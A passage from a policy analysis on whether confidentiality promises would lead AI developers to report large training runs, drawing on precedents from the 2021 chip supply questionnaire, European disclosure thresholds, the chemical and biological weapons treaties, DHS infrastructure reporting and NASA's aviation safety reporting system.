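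Regulators can already ask a firm's employees about its compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Such programs are well suited to training compute because a run above 10^26 operations needs a large team, and many of its members would know roughly how large the run was.

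## What other industries did when promised confidentiality

Governments have asked firms in other industries for confidential information, sometimes promising to keep it secret and sometimes not. The results partly test the model, in which a promise of confidentiality changes a firm's decision only if fear of a leak is what stops it from reporting. None of these cases involves AI, and the evidence rarely shows what the same firms would have done under a different promise.

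### The 2021 questionnaire to chip makers

The closest precedent comes from BIS itself. During the chip shortage of 2021, the Commerce Department spent months trying to learn how chip makers divided their output among customers, but many companies refused to hand over business data, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). On September 24, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked for written answers within 45 days to 26 questions, 13 for chip suppliers and 13 for chip buyers. It asked suppliers to list their inventories, their largest order backlogs and any plans to add capacity. It also asked them to name the top three customers for each product and estimate each customer's share of that product's sales.

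BIS said it would not publish proprietary information and would protect it from disclosure if the company marked every confidential page, cited a specific legal authority for keeping the information secret, and supplied a second version for the public. This promise was weaker than the one BIS later made to AI developers. Answering was voluntary, so section 705(d) probably did not apply.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that she might use the DPA to force them to answer, The Japan Times (2021) reported. The warning caused alarm in Taiwan, home of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, promised not to leak sensitive information, especially about customers, and called their trust one of the keys to the company's success. Taiwan's government said it would help companies that received "unreasonable requests", according to Euronews (2021).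 Some of TSMC's local investors sought a court injunction, Caixin (2021) reported. By late October, TSMC was saying it would never hand over confidential client information, according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021).

South Korean companies worried about competition. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) quotes a source who said that leaking all the data the US wanted "would undermine competition" and make it very easy for a client to choose one chip maker over another. Samsung and SK Hynix mostly sell memory chips, and a source thought memory makers had more to lose than contract manufacturers because one memory design goes into many devices. The industry minister planned to raise the matter with Raimondo in Washington.

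A stronger promise of confidentiality might have eased the fear of a leak, but it could not have addressed two other objections, which were about the US government itself reading the answers. A chip maker that names its customers to a government may lose their trust even if nobody leaks the list. Some people in China also feared that Washington would use the answers to sanction Chinese companies. Kim Young-woo, an analyst at SK Securities, told Lee and Yang that giving the US information about Chinese customers carried geopolitical risks.

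On the day of the deadline, Raimondo said she had called the heads of all the major chip producers and that all of them had promised to comply, Bloomberg reported. They complied but left some details out. TSMC gave no information about specific customers. Samsung said its contracts did not allow it to disclose customer information, and that it had discussed this with the Commerce Department first. The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021) adds that the Israeli company Tower Semiconductor withheld details of its backlog, products and past month's sales, citing non-disclosure agreements.

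According to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021), the Commerce Department had agreed to let companies group their sales under headings such as "automotive" and "mobile" instead of naming clients. ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* counted 67 companies that had provided data, about 40 of them publicly. Most of the public submissions gave no customer information.

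The public versions make companies look more secretive than they were. ASE, a Taiwanese company, left most columns of its public form blank but attached a data sheet that only the government could open, so its answers to the government may have been quite complete.

*Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2022) reports that the department received more than 150 responses, including answers from nearly every major chip producer, and praises their quality. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that "in a few instances" the department did not get what it needed and would go back to those companies one by one (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). She would not name the companies.

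The department still learned what it mainly wanted to know, without needing customers' names. Buyers' median inventory of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five, the main bottleneck was the capacity to make wafers, and Raimondo saw no evidence of hoarding. The department also shared its findings with foreign governments, a use the original notice had not mentioned.

The compromise resembles the compute bands an AI regulator could use, since companies disclosed less detail and the government could still answer its question. But BIS wanted to understand an industry, so it could drop the customers' names, while a regulator with a compute threshold has to know which developer crossed it. An AI developer's report would also mostly concern the developer itself, so it would break fewer promises to other companies. Cloud providers are the exception, because a report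 on a large cluster could reveal what their customers are training.

Chip makers might have had an easier time if BIS had compelled them to answer. Non-disclosure agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, so Samsung could have told its customers that it had no choice. Section 705(d) would also have protected the confidentiality of its answers. The compulsion that Raimondo threatened would therefore have given companies better secrecy, though none seems to have seen it that way.

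The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later used its compulsory power on the same industry. It conducted the study behind its *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) under section 705. In January 2024, the month of the AI survey, it sent compulsory questionnaires to a sample of companies about their use of older Chinese chips. BIS told recipients on its survey page that releasing identifiable answers would require a determination by the President, the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary who runs BIS. On that reading, the head of the agency that collects a compute report could also decide to release it.

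The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then published its overall findings in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, including that many companies knew little about where their chips came from. It could do so safely because it had surveyed enough companies, but a survey of AI developers would cover too few.

### European companies that stay small

The chip makers could refuse some questions because answering was voluntary, but European private companies have to publish accounts, in an amount of detail that depends on their size. Germany, for example, classifies a company as small unless it exceeds two of three limits for two years running: roughly €5 million in assets, €10 million in sales and 50 employees. A small company publishes only a condensed, unaudited balance sheet. A medium-sized one must have its accounts audited and publish an income statement showing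 its sales or gross profit, costs and final profit.

The government promises these companies no confidentiality, since the rule is meant to make their information public. In the model, p is 100%, and companies can lawfully avoid disclosure only by staying small.

*Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) estimates how many companies stay below a size limit to avoid a disclosure rule. Company sizes should be spread fairly smoothly, so without avoidance there would be about as many companies just above the limit as just below it. Avoidance would leave too many companies just below the limit and too few just above.

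They estimate that at least 8% of companies near the thresholds for publishing an income statement keep their size down to avoid crossing them. The average company that does so gives up more than 6% of its assets. A German company with €5.3 million in assets would have to give up about €320,000 to get just under €5 million, and would still need to stay under one of the other two limits. Companies would be unlikely to give up that much just to save a few hours of paperwork.

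It is harder to tell whether competitors are the reason. An income statement can show rivals which markets are profitable, and it helps customers and suppliers bargain. A rival that knows a company's profits and reserves can estimate how long the company would survive a price war. Economists call the resulting losses proprietary costs, and Bernard and colleagues found that several factors that determine these costs predict which companies stay small. This is good evidence that companies stay small because they fear disclosure, but it does not fully separate fear of competitors from fear of customers.

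Bernard and colleagues also found that companies stay small to avoid compulsory audits, and that this effect is about as large. An audit costs money and lets an outsider examine the books, but it reveals nothing to competitors. A promise of confidentiality would therefore remove only one of the reasons for staying small. The paperwork would be a far smaller share of the cost of an AI training run than an audit is of a small company's budget, but AI developers may be similarly uncomfortable with outside scrutiny.

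The size of the effect suggests how much training compute a developer might give up to avoid a report. A developer willing to give up 6% would keep a run just under 10^26 operations only if it had planned fewer than about 1.06 × 10^26. If its largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would outgrow that range in about two weeks, whereas a company whose assets grew 3% a year would take about two years to grow 6%. Developers might give up more than 6%, since compute matters to rivals and regulators in ways that a small company's accounts do not.

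There are also few AI developers. BIS expected no more than 15 to cross its thresholds, and 8% of 15 is about one. Researchers can detect companies clustering just under a limit when they have thousands of accounts to compare, but not with so few training runs.

### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

Chemical companies that handle large enough quantities of the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot avoid disclosure by changing themselves, as European companies do. The treaty, which took effect in 1997, requires member countries to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals and to open them to international inspectors. *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 made declarations and inspections compulsory for private companies in the United States.

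According to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, American companies' main worries about the treaty were losing trade secrets, being prosecuted or sued, effects on trade, and the cost of complying. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, wrote in 1993 that there was an unavoidable tradeoff between verifying compliance and protecting trade secrets, but thought companies could ease the problem by preparing in advance.

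The treaty's promise is far more detailed than section 705(d). The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to take away as little confidential information as possible. OPCW staff may see this information only if they need it for their work, and the head of the OPCW must report every year on how they handle it. Staff who leak it face discipline and, in serious cases, may lose their immunity from prosecution. Countries that receive confidential information from the OPCW must protect it too.

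The treaty also lets plants limit what inspectors see. Inspectors must consider proposals to protect sensitive equipment or information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The agreement for an individual plant specifies which areas inspectors may enter and how the plant will store confidential information on site. If one country accuses another of cheating, inspectors can visit under "managed access", which lets the plant cover equipment, log off its computers and remove papers. The plant must then show in some other way that it is not hiding weapons work.

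US law goes further, evidently because Congress did not think a promise of confidentiality was enough. Under the 1998 act, an official who willfully discloses a company's confidential information faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under section 705(d), and a company can sue the United States for damage caused by inspectors. The Senate also required that chemical samples taken in the United States stay in the country for analysis.

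American chemical companies largely accepted the arrangement, and their main trade association had campaigned for the treaty. Confidentiality was probably not the only reason. From 2000, treaty members had to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members, so American exporters would have lost business if the United States had stayed out. Inspections have since become routine enough for the UK government (2016) to publish a guide for plant staff, covering the process from the first notification to the procedures after the visit. Because inspections were mandatory, the case shows that companies could tolerate them, but not that they would have volunteered.

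The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The draft included compulsory declarations, random visits to check them, and investigations of alleged cheating, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. One version of its confidentiality article would have let the protocol's new organization request only the information it needed and use it only for the protocol's purposes. OpenAI asked BIS to accept a similar limit.

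The United States rejected the draft on July 25, 2001, and the talks collapsed. U.S. negotiator Donald Mahley said in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol (2001)* that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". Asked afterwards, he denied that pressure from drug companies had decided the matter.

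PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, supported the draft protocol's annual declarations and investigations of alleged cheating, but companies worried about losing trade secrets and pressed for managed access. A badly handled visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994, which the State Department had coordinated, had added to their worry. The limits they wanted weakened inspections, which added to officials' doubts that the protocol could catch violators. The United States rejected the draft partly because it thought the draft protected secrets too little, and partly because the protections already in it made inspections less useful.

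Other countries judged the same promise differently. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, argued that strong support from US allies showed that the safeguards were adequate. It suggested that Washington wanted to avoid embarrassing questions about its own biological research. If so, the US government was like a firm that fears the regulator more than a leak. US allies also had drug companies with secrets to protect, which supports the think tank's view that the confidentiality terms were not the main obstacle.

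The success of the chemical treaty did not make the biological one easier. In 2010 Mahley said one US concern was that many countries saw the chemical treaty as a model for the protocol (Dando and Whitby 2025). A plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so inspectors need to see more of it than of a chemical plant, and a microbe that took years to develop could be carried out in a vial.

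Training compute lies between the two. A large training run needs so much hardware that it is easier to find than a small laboratory, and a regulator could check the calculation on the developer's premises, as chemical inspectors leave confidential papers at the plant. But chemical companies can hide whatever has nothing to do with weapons, and that would not work for compute because it is what the regulator wants to know. Managed access could protect the developer's data, code and methods, but only giving the compute figure as a range or after a delay would protect the figure itself.

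### Infrastructure owners

Chemical companies had to submit to inspection, but in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, Congress asked owners of power plants, water systems, computer networks and other critical infrastructure to voluntarily report their weaknesses to the government. In return it offered almost everything that the trade associations later requested from BIS. Qualifying information would be exempt from FOIA and from state public records laws. Agencies could use it only for protecting infrastructure and a few related purposes, such as criminal investigations. No one, including the government, could use it directly in a civil lawsuit against a company that had submitted it in good faith, and officials who knowingly leaked it faced prison and dismissal.

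Very few companies responded to the Department of Homeland Security's program. It opened in February 2004 and had received six submissions after three months, according to Route Fifty's *Response slow to DHS protected info sharing* (2004). The program manager said this was not necessarily bad news, because his office had feared a flood of data on the first day. *Not Much Infrastructure Information Is Being Shared*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, gives a later total of 29 submissions, 22 of which the department had accepted as protected.

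By January 2006 the number of submissions had risen to about 290, according to a GAO audit published that April. The department had by then trained about 750 people to handle the information, more than two for each submission. The rise from six to 290 in under two years suggests that companies grew more comfortable with the program, or that the department got better at publicizing it. But the total was still tiny for the number of companies that own infrastructure.

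According to the Center for Effective Government, some companies had told the department in comments on its proposed rule that the protections were inadequate. The head of an information technology trade association blamed daunting paperwork and a lack of confidence in the program. GAO's *Information Sharing* attributed the problem to the department not having decided what information it needed, how it would use it, who would be allowed to see it, or how companies would benefit. A year later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure* still described distrust of the department and fear that it would release sensitive information as recurring barriers.

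The model explains part of this. A company that ignores a voluntary program pays no fine and has nothing to conceal, so qF + S is zero. Even if a perfect promise reduced both R and pL to zero, the company would still have to do the paperwork, B, for no obvious benefit. Companies also may not have believed the promise. Congress had written it into law, but companies had no record of how the department behaved and could not see who was reading their submissions.

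An AI developer facing a compulsory survey could not legally stay silent, so the program is a better guide to voluntary arrangements, such as the 2026 scheme that gives the government early access to models. The program also covered information that would mostly help attackers if it leaked, such as a weakness in a power plant, whereas a leaked compute figure would mostly help a competitor.

### Pilots and the aviation regulator

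The aviation program is also voluntary, but it has attracted far more reports. A crash in 1974 revealed that people in aviation were not sharing what they knew about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started a reporting program in 1975 but soon decided that people would report more if somebody else received the reports. Since 1976 it has paid NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can describe incidents in which they think safety suffered.

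NASA promises to remove the names of people and companies from each report. The FAA agrees not to ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone, and NASA agrees not to provide them, as FAA's *Advisory Circular AC* explains. Federal regulations forbid the FAA to use a report, or anything derived from it, for discipline or other adverse action, according to NASA (2021). Reports of accidents or crimes are not protected, and NASA passes them on to the authorities.

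Pilots also receive limited immunity. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, such as flying at the wrong altitude, it can still record the violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years, and the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), says pilots often file to obtain this waiver.

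NASA has received well over a million reports since 1976. This total doesn't show how much anonymity and immunity each contributed to the success, because pilots received both. But immunity gives pilots a reason to file apart from secrecy, since a pilot who doesn't report a mistake loses that protection if the FAA finds out.

Much of this would not transfer to compute reports. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report about a confusing runway sign, and the report is still useful. A regulator could hardly remove a developer's name from a report of a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, because it wants to know who is training the model, and anyone who follows the industry could guess the name anyway. Pilots also report as individuals whose careers may depend on one license, while a large developer can survive a fine.

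Changing who receives the reports may be more useful. If developers distrust BIS because it can act against them, Congress could require them to report to a body with no enforcement powers, which would pass on only what the law required. The 1975 program supports this idea, because the FAA concluded that its role as regulator was discouraging reports.

### When secrecy was enough

The cases differ in whether firms had a duty to answer and in whether the government limited its own use of the answers.

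| Case | Duty to answer | Promise of secrecy | Limits on use | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip questionnaire | No, but a threat of one | Yes, for marked information | None in the notice | More than 150 answers, many without customers' names |
| European accounts | Yes, above a certain size | No | None | At least 8% of companies near the threshold stayed smaller |
| Chemical inspections | Yes | Yes, with limits on access | Inspectors check only compliance with the treaty | Companies largely accepted inspection |
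| Infrastructure program | No | Yes | Yes, including in civil lawsuits | About 290 submissions in two years |
| Aviation reports | No | Yes, and NASA removes names | Yes, including a waiver of penalties | Well over a million reports since 1976 |

The biological protocol does not fit in the table because it never took effect.

Chemical companies come closest to showing that confidentiality can be enough. Companies that made dyes or pesticides had little to fear from a ban on chemical weapons, so they worried mainly about their trade secrets, which the treaty and the 1998 act addressed directly. An AI developer that crosses a compute threshold has more to fear from regulation, even if its training run is lawful, because the government chose the threshold to identify the models that concern it most.

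Pressure to answer probably mattered more than the wording of the promise. BIS made a fairly weak promise, but with a threat and telephone calls from Raimondo it received more than 150 responses in 45 days. The infrastructure program made a much stronger promise and took nearly two years to collect 290. The comparison is rough, because filling in a questionnaire about a shortage everyone wanted to end is easier than documenting the weaknesses of a power plant. Still, it suggests that a better-worded confidentiality clause would bring in few additional reports if firms can safely ignore the program.

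Limits on how reports could be used were most valuable where a report could incriminate the person who filed it, as when a pilot reports flying at the wrong altitude. Immunity from penalties would give an AI developer little reason to report a run above 10^26 operations, because such a run is not a violation. Immunity could help with mistakes, however. If a developer had counted pre-training and fine-tuning separately and later realized that the total had crossed the threshold, a rule like the pilots' would waive the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the developer corrected it within ten days.

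None of these programs protects firms from new rules. The FAA cannot use a pilot's report to punish that pilot, but it does use the program's findings to correct weaknesses in the aviation system, which is the program's purpose. Pilots seem to tolerate this because a new rule applies to all of them and no single report is likely to cause one. AI developers cannot rely on this because there are so few of them, and a developer whose report prompted a rule would be one of the few companies it applied to.
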